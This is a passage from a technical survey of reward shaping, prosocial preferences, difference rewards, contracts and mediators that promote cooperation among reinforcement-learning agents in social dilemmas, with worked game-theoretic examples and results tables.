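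Shaping can help learners find a cooperative equilibrium that already exists. The Q-learners that Bertrand and colleagues studied learned to cooperate only if their estimates after mutual cooperation started high enough. Suppose γ is 0.6 and the estimates start at 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting in every situation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, two copies of the learner end up alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A potential of 2 on "both cooperated last round" has the same effect as starting the two estimates for that situation at 3 and 4, and the copies then learn to cooperate in every round.

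Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the idea with two separate learners. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and γ was 0.9. Of the 16 deterministic policies that remember one round, they found that three are subgame perfect when both players follow them: permanent defection, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. They derived their potential from win-stay, lose-shift, which earns the most when players sometimes explore. Without exploration or the added 1, the potential is 20 if the players' last moves matched and 18 if they differed.

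Each pair played 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. The table gives the agent's average reward over the last 5,000 rounds, excluding the added 1.

| Agent | Against a Q-learner: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Against a partner that always cooperates: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | 0.51 | 1.78 | 1.92 | 2.97 |
| Q-learner with shaping | 1.25 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 2.97 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 2.00 |

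Shaping mainly improved the bad runs. The median hardly changed, and the upper quartile fell slightly. Babes and colleagues describe the shaped agent as leading its partner to cooperate consistently, but in a quarter of runs it averaged 1.25 or less. As the theorem predicts, it also exploited the unconditional cooperator as fully as an ordinary learner did, since defecting was still the best response. Tit-for-tat led the Q-learner to cooperate more reliably than the shaped agent did, but earned a third less against the unconditional cooperator.

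The benefit also depended on how fast the partner learned. A potential acts like a set of starting estimates that experience gradually replaces. If the partner adapts too slowly, the shaped agent learns to respond to the partner's current behaviour before the partner has learned to cooperate.

A badly chosen potential can make the outcome worse. Devlin and Kudenko studied a game in which the first of two agents chooses between a safe option, worth 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, the agents get 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe option is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risk and matching on either action. Over 100 runs, the agents reached the following outcomes:

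| Shaping | Runs that reached the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| High potential on matching | 100% |
| High potential on failing to match | 0% |

With the misleading potential, the agents settled on the safe option. The mismatched state had the highest potential, but the agents did not learn to mismatch because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) object that potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee a more efficient equilibrium. They instead design incentives, such as road tolls, that change the equilibria.

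### Plain bonuses

A plain bonus rewards an act or a state without taking anything back. Devlin and Kudenko also tried this in their coordination game, giving the agents a bonus of 30 each time they reached the state that follows a failure to match. The agents learned to mismatch because the bonus was larger than the loss of 10.

A bonus for a "cooperative" act can likewise change the donation game, but agents trained on such a bonus are no longer self-interested. If each player gets an extra 0.5 for cooperating, it loses only 0.5 by doing so, and the lowest γ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation falls from 1/3 to 1/6. With a bonus above 1, cooperating is the dominant action even if the game is played only once.

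Plain bonuses can also reward useless repetition. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each player gets a bonus of 3 whenever the pair starts cooperating after a round in which it didn't. If the players cooperate in every round, each collects the bonus once and has a shaped return of 23. If they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, each gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a return of about 26.3. They earn more by repeatedly breaking off cooperation, although their average game reward per round falls from 2 to 1. Under potential-based shaping, the penalty for stopping cooperation would cancel the bonus for starting it, so the cycle would earn them no extra return from shaping.

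### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this leaves the incentives unchanged if each state's potential is fixed when the agent enters the state and the same value is subtracted from its reward when it leaves. The potentials then cancel in the sum, as before.

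They tested this with potentials that never settled, drawing a new one at random between 0 and 50 each time an agent entered a state. In a version of the coordination game where the safe option was worth 5, unshaped agents learned the best policy in less than 10% of runs. Agents with random potentials learned it more often, apparently because the random rewards changed what they explored. None of the agents settled on mismatched actions. In a maze, random potentials slowed down a single agent, but it still found the shortest route.

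*MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this result to reward agents for their contributions to a team, which it re-estimates during training. But Bahrpeyma warns that common training methods can break the guarantee. Many learners store past steps and reuse them later. Suppose the potential of mutual cooperation rises from 10 to 12 after the steps are stored. If the program updates the bonus for entering that state but not the penalty for leaving it, the agent keeps a net bonus of 2γ for each visit, which works like a plain bonus. Using the new potential for both avoids this problem, but the learner's target still changes whenever the potential does. The theorem covers only which policies are best, not whether a neural network will find them.

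### Learning a reward that preserves equilibria

Designing a good potential requires some knowledge of the game. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead trains a neural network to produce the shaped reward. The training uses pairs of recorded stretches of play, and the network learns to give a higher total to whichever stretch earned more game reward. The agents then learn from the network's reward, which replaces the game reward and gives feedback at every step.

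A different theorem justifies the method. It applies to games in which nothing is random. If an agent's learned reward ranks every possible course of play in the same order as its game reward, then its best responses to the other agents' fixed policies are the same under both rewards. If this is true for every agent, the Nash equilibria are also the same.

This guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, because a ranking doesn't include how much better one outcome is than another. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, hunting the stag is better if the partner hunts it with probability above 1/2. Raising the 4 to 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers this threshold to 1/8, so the equilibrium in which both players randomise changes. In practice, the network also learns the ranking only approximately.

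Abboud and Gal tested the method on groups of 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to reach a series of targets on a grid without colliding. The environment delivered rewards only every 20 steps. The learned reward generally led to better results than no shaping or a hand-designed potential based on distance, especially in the larger groups. It had no advantage when the agents received rewards at every step.

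Some agents learned to step back and forth, collecting a small reward half the time without getting anywhere. The environment's own reward made this possible, and shaping that leaves the incentives unchanged cannot correct flaws in that reward. Training the network on a narrow range of behaviour reinforced the habit, and more exploration reduced it.

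## Reward shaping that makes agents value the collective

Potential-based shaping leaves each agent's best choices unchanged, so it can't make two agents cooperate in a single donation game. To get cooperation there, a designer has to change the incentives, usually by making each agent's reward depend partly on what the others receive. Such agents are no longer self-interested, but studying them shows how far a designer must depart from self-interest to get cooperation.

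### A weight on the other agent's reward

Suppose A's shaped reward is its own game reward plus α times B's. Cooperating lowers A's game reward by c and raises B's by b, so A cooperates if

αb > c, which means α > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for α is 1/3, the same as the lowest γ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation. In both cases A loses c now and counts a benefit of b at a reduced weight. That weight is γ in the repeated game, where A receives the benefit one round later, and α with shaping, where B receives it.

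The two incentives can also work together. If both players have the same α and follow grim trigger, mutual cooperation is worth 2 + 2α per round to each, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 3 − α. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if

γ ≥ (1 − 3α)/(3 − α).

With α = 0.2, the lowest γ falls from 1/3 to 1/7.

When α is above 1/3, cooperating is the dominant action. Agents then need no memory or threats to cooperate, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium that learners could settle on. A high γ only makes cooperation one of several equilibria.

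A single threshold is enough in the donation game only because the effect of cooperating on each player's payoff doesn't depend on what the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so it requires an α above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so it requires an α above only 1/4. If α is 0.5, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and in any equilibrium where neither player randomises, one cooperates and the other exploits it.

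An agent with a high α is also easy to exploit. If A has an α of 0.5 and B is self-interested, A cooperates while B defects, so A gets −1 in every round and B gets 3. More training won't correct this, because A's shaped reward for cooperating is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get by defecting. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that it may not be rational for independent, self-interested agents to adopt added motivations like this. The objection is weak if one designer trains all the agents, but strong if each agent has a different owner.

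Giving weight to the other players' rewards also does not protect outsiders. If the players are the two sellers whose high prices cost buyers a total of 5, an α above 1/3 makes each seller keep its price high even if they meet only once.

### Exchanging rewards

Instead of adding a term to each agent's reward, a designer can have the agents exchange fixed shares of what they earn. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its game reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

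Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ Rⱼ, where j runs over the other agents.

In the donation game, cooperating lowers A's reward after the exchange by sc and raises it by (1 − s)b. A therefore cooperates if

s < b/(b + c), which here means s < 3/4.

An agent that keeps 3/4 of its own reward and receives 1/4 of its partner's gives its partner's reward a third as much weight as its own, so this is the same threshold as α = 1/3. But an exchange only moves existing reward between agents, which partly protects a lone cooperator. At s = 3/4, a lone cooperator ends up with 0 instead of −1, and the defector with 2 instead of 3. This protection depends on the defector paying its share, and self-interested agents would need a reason to agree to that.

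The self-interest level of a game is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still every agent's best choice. In a social dilemma with n agents, it can't be lower than 1/n, because at that share every agent receives an equal part of the total reward, and cooperating always raises that total.

The level can fall sharply as the group grows. Suppose each of n agents can put 1 into a common pool, which the game multiplies by 3 and divides equally. If each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, an agent that contributes loses s and gains 3/n after the exchange, so it contributes if s is below 3/n. Agents can therefore keep up to 75% of their rewards in a group of four, 30% in a group of ten and 3% in a group of 100. Willis and colleagues found that in some games the level doesn't fall as the group grows. It depends on how the agents affect one another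 and on who may transfer reward to whom.

### Measuring the level in larger games

In the donation game, one can calculate the self-interest level by hand. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates it by training agents in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games:

- **Commons Harvest.** Seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more remain in the patch, and never grow back once a patch is empty.
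- **Clean Up.** This is the seven-agent river-cleaning game described earlier.
- **Externality Mushrooms.** Five agents eat mushrooms that reward the eater alone, everyone equally, or everyone except the eater. A fourth type destroys the mushrooms that reward only the eater.

The researchers first trained one agent alone and then added others one at a time, with each agent keeping its whole reward. In Commons Harvest, a single agent earned more than any larger group did in total. Groups of two to four managed the orchard well in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven quickly ate everything and nothing grew back. Impatience alone can't explain the collapse, since the lone agent preserved the apples. An agent gets the whole benefit of picking an apple but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and its share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

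The researchers then lowered s in steps and continued training from these selfish policies. They estimated the level as the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish policies makes this a demanding test, because the agents must abandon an established habit of defecting. The average totals near the threshold were:

| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
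|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. With seven agents, an agent that keeps 29% of its reward gives each other agent's reward 0.4 times the weight of its own, and one that keeps 25% gives it 0.5 times the weight. By this measure, agents need somewhat more concern for others in both games than in the donation game, where the weight is 1/3.

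In one recorded Clean Up run, three agents cleaned the river at the start of each episode but left as soon as apples appeared. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full time. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the others' harvest.

Externality Mushrooms has no self-interest level, because it turned out not to be a social dilemma. Exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total reward, and the group did best when one agent used the supposedly selfish policy. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same type grow, so an agent that eats the shared type benefits later when others eat the new ones. Self-interested agents should therefore prefer the shared type, but agents that started in a full group failed to discover this. Independent learners can thus do poorly because they fail to learn what is in their own interest, and changing their incentives won't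 fix that.

The estimates also depend on the agents' earlier training. New groups of agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate at a share slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. Agents that have not yet learned to defect may therefore need less reward exchange than agents that have.

### Team rewards and difference rewards

A team reward gives every agent the group's total, or an equal share of it. This gives each agent an incentive to do what is best for the group, but its reward also depends on what everyone else did, so it may not be able to tell whether its own action helped. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves a version of this with two systems of agents that choose 0 or 1 at random. The team reward equals agent 1's choice in one system and agent 2's in the other. Both systems produce the same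 distribution of team rewards, so nobody could tell from that distribution alone which agent had contributed.

Difference rewards remove much of this noise. Let G(a) be the group's welfare after the joint action a. As *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) defines it, agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a default action).

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did. If another action would raise G by 2, it would also raise Dᵢ by 2, so the agent's best responses are the same as under a team reward. In the donation game, G is twice the number of cooperators. With defection as the default, A's difference reward is 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, whatever B does.

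Difference rewards help more in larger groups. Suppose each of 100 agents can give up 1 unit of reward to give the others 3 in total, and each does so half the time. Cooperating raises the team reward by 2, but the other 99 agents' choices make the team reward vary with a standard deviation of about 10. An agent learning from the team reward would have to try each action about 200 times before the effect was twice its standard error. With difference rewards, one trial of each action is enough.

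*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compared team rewards with difference rewards using the same learning method. Eight simulated firefighting units had to contain a randomly spreading fire. To calculate each unit's difference reward, the simulator replayed the step without that unit's intervention but with the same random events. The burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6% with a team reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs.

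Assigning credit by replaying the episode requires a simulator that can be reset to any moment. A common substitute is to train a neural network to predict the team's return for each action, then credit the agent with the difference between predictions. In Moghaddasi's test, this worked no better than using the team reward. The networks predicted returns well, but they gave individual actions 9 to 42 times as much credit as replaying the episode did.

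Even when the calculation is exact, two units that treat the same area each get no credit, since the other's work would have been enough. The guarantee about incentives also covers only a single decision. Over many steps, an agent's earlier actions change the starting point for later comparisons, so a unit rewarded for the burning it prevents could in principle gain by letting the fire grow first.

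Teams of language models face the same problem when they share a single reward for a joint answer. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead rewards each model for how much worse the result would be without it, so a model that merely goes along with the others gets no reward.

An agent that does nothing under a team reward has failed to learn that its help matters. It isn't free-riding out of self-interest, because helping would raise its own reward too. Difference rewards can correct this failure, but they still require measuring the group's welfare. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that the collective reward may be unavailable in realistic settings, for example because it is private. They add that agents trained on it adapt too closely to their training partners.

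### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of inequality instead, using a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain human behaviour. Agent i's shaped reward is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − e/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where N is the number of agents and j runs over the others. The weight e penalises an agent for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and g penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt.

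In the donation game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while its partner gets −1, so a guilt weight of g reduces its shaped reward to 3 − 4g. Cooperating gives it 2, which is better if g is above 1/4. If its partner defects, the player still does better by defecting, which gives 0, than by cooperating, which gives −1 − 4e, where e is the weight on envy. A guilt weight above 1/4 therefore turns the donation game into a stag hunt. With g = 0.5 and no envy, a player should cooperate if its partner does so more than half the time. With e = 0.5 as well, that threshold rises to three-quarters, because envy lowers the reward for cooperating alone.

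In longer games, agents receive rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. Five agents played *Cleanup* (an earlier version of *Clean Up*) and *Harvest*, which is set in a shared orchard. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

Guilt worked best in *Cleanup*. Two of the five agents learned to clean regularly, since producing apples for others was the quickest way to stop being ahead. But this required most of the group to feel guilt, and the researchers acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Envy did not have this benefit in *Cleanup*, because fining an agent doesn't teach it to clean.

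In *Harvest*, a single envious agent was enough to teach the others restraint, by fining those that took too many apples. This preserved the orchard, but the fines used up much of the group's gain. An owner might still have reason to want such an agent, because it defends itself.

Both effects depended on timing. When the researchers delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefits disappeared. The penalties seem to work partly by giving an agent a signal, long before the apples run out, that defecting does harm.

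### Givers and takers

Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how a person wants to divide rewards between themselves and others. It can be expressed as an angle θ, where an agent weights its own reward by cos θ and the other agent's by sin θ. An agent at 0° values only its own reward, one at 45° values both equally, and one at 90° values only the other's. In the donation game, an agent cooperates if tan θ is above 1/3, which means θ is above about 18°.

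McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the angle as a target instead:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θᵢ − arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)|,

where r̄ is the average reward of the other agents and w sets how much the target matters. The arctangent is the angle of the division that actually occurred. It ignores how large the rewards are, so an agent at 45° is as satisfied with 1 each as with 100 each, apart from its own reward.

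The agents trained in populations of 30 and played in groups of five. In uniform populations, all the agents had the same target, while in mixed populations the targets varied around an average. An equality score of 1 means every agent earned the same.

| Population | Orchard: total reward | Orchard: equality | *Cleanup*: total reward | *Cleanup*: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
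| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists at 90° produced a lot, but very unequally. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, so most became givers and a few specialised in taking.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences help a group avoid this split. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because they had no uniform population at 75°, so the good results in the last row could come from a moderate level of altruism instead of diversity. At an average of 45°, where one can compare the two kinds of population directly, diversity made little difference. Among the mixed populations, those with more variation had slightly higher median rewards in the orchard when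 the average angle was high, but the researchers found no significant effect of this kind in *Cleanup*.

### Fairness as the objective

A fair objective can also prevent a split between givers and takers. Xu and colleagues trained agents on the logarithms of returns:

Jᵢ = log Vᵢ + α Σⱼ log Vⱼ, where j runs over the other agents.

With α = 1, every agent maximises the product of all the agents' returns, which is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms. An extra apple raises this sum more if it goes to an agent that has few, because the logarithm rises most steeply near zero.

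For a social dilemma played once, they prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if α is at least log(T/R) / log(R/S). Logarithms require positive payoffs, so we must add a constant to the donation game's payoffs, and the threshold depends on the constant. Adding 2 gives payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of about 0.16. Adding 10 raises the threshold to 0.28, and it approaches 1/3 as the constant grows. Reaching the threshold doesn't rule out mutual defection, which, with 2 added, remains an equilibrium until α exceeds about 0.76.

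Xu and colleagues tested the fair objective with seven agents in *Clean Up*. With α = 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 when every agent maximised the sum of returns. All seven agents ate similar numbers of apples under the fair objective, whereas under the sum only two learned to harvest and the others cleaned or did nothing.

Oddly, the agents trained to maximise the sum got a lower sum than the other group. They must have learned badly, since perfect learners would have matched that group. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because each agent received reward from the others' harvests whatever it did. In line with this, the fair objective also worked better when agents gave less weight to one another, and the group ate most with α = 0.7 and least with α = 1. Xu and colleagues tested only one environment and acknowledge that newer learning methods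 might improve the results for the sum.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines altruism and fairness in one formula for two agents with positive returns:

u = (wR₁^ρ + (1 − w)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The agent's own return R₁ has weight w, and ρ sets how much the agent dislikes inequality. When ρ = 1, the objective is a weighted sum of the returns. As ρ approaches 0 with equal weights, the agent ranks outcomes by the product of the returns.

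The best setting for *Cleanup* gave the agent's own return a weight of only 0.3, with ρ = 0.2. In a version where cleaning failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, and the pair earned 0.31 per step. With a team reward, the pair earned 0.18 per step, and in all ten runs one agent cleaned while the other only collected apples. Raising the weight on the other's return made agents clean more, but extreme altruism made the rewards and the work very unequal. A stronger preference for fairness spread the work more evenly without increasing it much.

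### Preferences without access to others' rewards

Most of these methods require agents to know one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) instead has each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees happen to the others. An agent that has earned 1 by eating an apple assumes that another agent earns 1 when it eats one. Morri and colleagues' agents also judge a partner by imagining themselves in its place, but Mohamed and colleagues' agents use their estimates for the same kinds of altruism and inequity aversion as the earlier methods.

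Their clearest test was a game called Escape Room. With five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same time for any agent at the door to get 10. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1, so the best total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Self-interested learners never pulled the lever and got 0. The best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

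In *Clean Up*, the most productive group was five altruists that saw the true rewards. Together they ate 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest got none, and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards ate about 12% fewer apples, but split both the apples and the cleaning about equally.

These agents did better than inequity-averse agents that could see the true rewards, because their estimates also included each agent's expected future rewards. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner is about to eat too. If agents compare only past rewards and dislike being ahead, they may refuse to eat.

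Estimated rewards worked less well in Commons Harvest. Altruists that used them earned twice the total reward of self-interested learners, but altruists that used the true rewards earned more. When agents could see only the area around themselves, the estimates of future reward became misleading and the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating, although some altruistic agents continued.

The method also assumes that agents value the same things. When two of the five agents in *Clean Up* got a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1, the group still cooperated, but the agents didn't leave more apples for the two that valued them more. Agents must see each other's observations and actions during training, so the method only partly solves the problem of private information. An owner must still be willing to deploy an agent that values other agents' welfare.

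### When altruism makes the worst outcome worse

Making agents care more about others can create equilibria that are bad for the group. Suppose two agents use an old system that gives each of them 1. If one switches to a new system alone, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both switch, each gets 3. Self-interested agents both switch, since switching is better for each whatever the other does. But if each agent maximises the total, neither wants to switch first, because that would lower the total from 2 to 1. Both can therefore remain on the old system, even though switching together would raise the total to 6.

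Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism*, studied this effect in congestion games, where players choose roads or other resources whose cost rises in proportion to how many use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) give the resulting bound on the price of anarchy in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*:

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

α runs from 0 for selfish players to 1 for players that consider only the total cost. The total cost at the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the lowest possible when players are selfish, and 3 times when they are fully altruistic. These ratios are worst cases across all such games, so they don't mean that altruism usually increases congestion. Chen and colleagues found one class of congestion games in which the bound on this ratio falls as altruism rises, and another class of games in which altruism doesn't affect it.

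Making only some agents altruistic can leave the group worse off. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied roads shared by altruistic self-driving cars and selfish human commuters. In the worst case, the mixture produces more total congestion than if every driver were selfish, and the possible harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic. Selfish drivers can take the space that altruists leave. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) proves that on some simple road networks, more altruists always help if every driver can use every route. A designer who controls only some of the agents should therefore check how the others will respond before making their own agents more altruistic.

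### Reward functions that language models write

These weights and terms are hard to choose by hand, so researchers have begun to use language models to write reward functions as code. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) tested this in cooperative tasks, where the agents share the reward for success but may get individual bonuses along the way.

In one task, a cooking game, a counter separates two chefs. One must pass ingredients across it so that the other can cook a soup with three onions. The game's standard bonuses go to whichever chef performs a step, and they give a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup. Agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None of the soups were valid, and nearly all contained only one onion.

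Urgun and Gungor gave the language model GPT-6.1 Sol tools to inspect the game and run short training tests, along with measurements of whether a proposed reward favoured useless actions. In its first round, the model penalised invalid soups. The chefs stopped making them but made no valid ones either. The model then shared the bonus for placing ingredients between both chefs, and they started to deliver soups.

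The final reward led to an average score of 87, compared with 37 for the same model without the measurements and 66 for a hand-written reward that shared the bonuses equally. With only five training runs per reward, the advantage over the hand-written reward could be due to chance. The researchers also ran each search for a reward function only once.

Urgun and Gungor also tried giving the hand-written reward's bonuses only to the acting chef, without changing their total. The average score fell from 66 to 0.4. The same kind of change to the model's reward also cut the score to 0.4, because the chef who supplied the ingredients stopped supplying them. That chef would still have received half the reward for every valid soup, but this reward apparently came too late and too rarely for the chef to learn from it.

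A language model could use the same procedure to design rewards for a social dilemma, but someone would still have to specify what counts as a good outcome. The researchers did this here by selecting rewards based on the team's score.

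## Contracts, mediators and payments between self-interested agents

Reward shaping changes what the agents value, which their owners may not want. A designer can instead leave the agents self-interested and change the rules so that each agent gains by cooperating. For example, the rules might allow agents to sign contracts, have a mediator act for them, or pay each other for help. When the rules include payments, an agent's reward includes the payments it receives minus those it makes.

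### A contract that makes cooperation dominant

Suppose the players of a single donation game sign a contract under which a player who defects alone pays f to the player who cooperated. The rewards become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets f − 1, B gets 3 − f |
| **A defects** | A gets 3 − f, B gets f − 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 2 > 3 − f. If B defects, A does better by cooperating when f − 1 > 0. Both conditions hold when f is above 1, so cooperation is the dominant action. With f = 1.5, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.5. Both players therefore cooperate and get 2 each, and nobody pays. They need no patience or memory, unlike players who rely on repetition.

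*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) defines a contract as a rule that moves reward between agents depending on the state and their actions, without changing the total. The agents can still choose any action. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the agents accept. Otherwise they play the original game.

In the donation game, each player gets 2 with the contract and 0 without it, so each has a good reason to accept. But if both must accept and they decide at the same time, both rejecting is also an equilibrium, because neither can bring the contract into force alone. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that rejecting every contract and defecting remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is a weak equilibrium, because a player loses nothing by accepting in case the other does too.

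### A mediator that acts for the players

A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for any player who delegates to it. The players know its plan in advance. In the donation game, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A's reward is then:

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
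| **A cooperates** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **A defects** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Both players delegating is an equilibrium, because a player who stopped delegating would get at most 0 instead of 2. Delegating is never worse for a player than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but a defector could switch to delegating at no risk.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can support any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Repeating the game can do the same if the players are patient enough.

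Contracts can also help when cooperation would leave one player worse off. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which player 1 can either take a reward of 1 or give player 2 a reward of 10. A mediator can't persuade player 1 to help, because player 1 would lose 1. But if player 2 commits to paying 5 for the help, both gain. Similarly, in *Clean Up*, no self-interested agent would agree to clean the river full time unless the others paid it.

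In larger groups, the mediator's plan must specify what happens when only some members delegate. Suppose ten agents can each put 1 into a pool, which the game triples and shares equally. If the mediator contributes only when all ten delegate, each gets 2 by delegating and nobody gains by refusing. But one agent that refuses by mistake reduces everyone's reward to 0. If the mediator contributes whenever at least nine delegate, contributions continue after one refusal, but an agent that refuses while the others delegate gets 2.7 and they get 1.7 each. A plan that tolerates refusals therefore gives each agent a reason to refuse and rely on the others' contributions.

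### Promises that nobody has to accept

Players could also make binding promises of payment without anyone else's agreement. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which players announce such promises at the same time and then choose their actions. They found that the promises don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when everyone has full information and enforcement is free.

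In one of their examples, two players, A and B, get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −1. If each promised to pay the other 2 for cooperating, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium. But A can do better by instead promising to pay B slightly more than 1 for every act of cooperation, including A's own. The only equilibrium is then for A to defect and B to cooperate, which gives A almost 3.

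B loses 2 by cooperating when A cooperates but only 1 when A defects, so A can get B to cooperate for a smaller payment by defecting. Either player can secure almost 3 this way if the other promises nothing. A player can also cancel the other's promises by offering to pay the same amounts back. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 2, so it can't be part of an equilibrium in which the players choose definite promises.

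The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 is different, because cooperating always costs 1. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 1.5 if it is the only one to defect. These two promises have the same effect as the contract above, and neither player can gain by changing its own. If A changes its promise and still cooperates, it gets at most 2. If it defects, it has to pay at least 1 to get B to cooperate, so it again gets at most 3 − 1 = 2. Jackson and Wilkie reach the same conclusion for this game with 1 added to every payoff.

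Unilateral promises can produce cooperation in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, including the one Tewolde and colleagues use, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They are therefore too general when they cite this work as showing that such promises won't produce cooperation. If the payoffs are T, R, P and S, from highest to lowest, promises fail when T − (P − S) is larger than R. This happens in the common version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because a player could get almost 4 by defecting and paying the other to cooperate.

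Contracts that need acceptance can avoid this problem if they also stop the players from making other deals. Jackson and Wilkie warn that without such a clause, a player who has signed may still make a new promise that undoes part of the contract.

A third player also makes promises more effective. Suppose A commits to cooperating by promising to pay a large sum M to every other player if it defects. With only two players, B can cancel this by promising to pay M back. With three, B would have to pay A 2M to cancel it, but would receive only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium. The third player may have no role in the game except to hold deposits.

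Promises can also support harmful cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie describe two sellers of identical products who each promise to pay their rival half the monopoly profit if they undercut the rival's price. Both can then charge the monopoly price. If the sellers choose quantities instead of prices, promises can't support the monopoly outcome.

### Who proposes and who gains

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in any fully observed Markov game where one agent proposes a contract from a rich enough set, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. All the agents must accept the contract simultaneously, so the result also assumes that each agent votes as if its own vote could decide the outcome. Otherwise, they could all reject a good contract.

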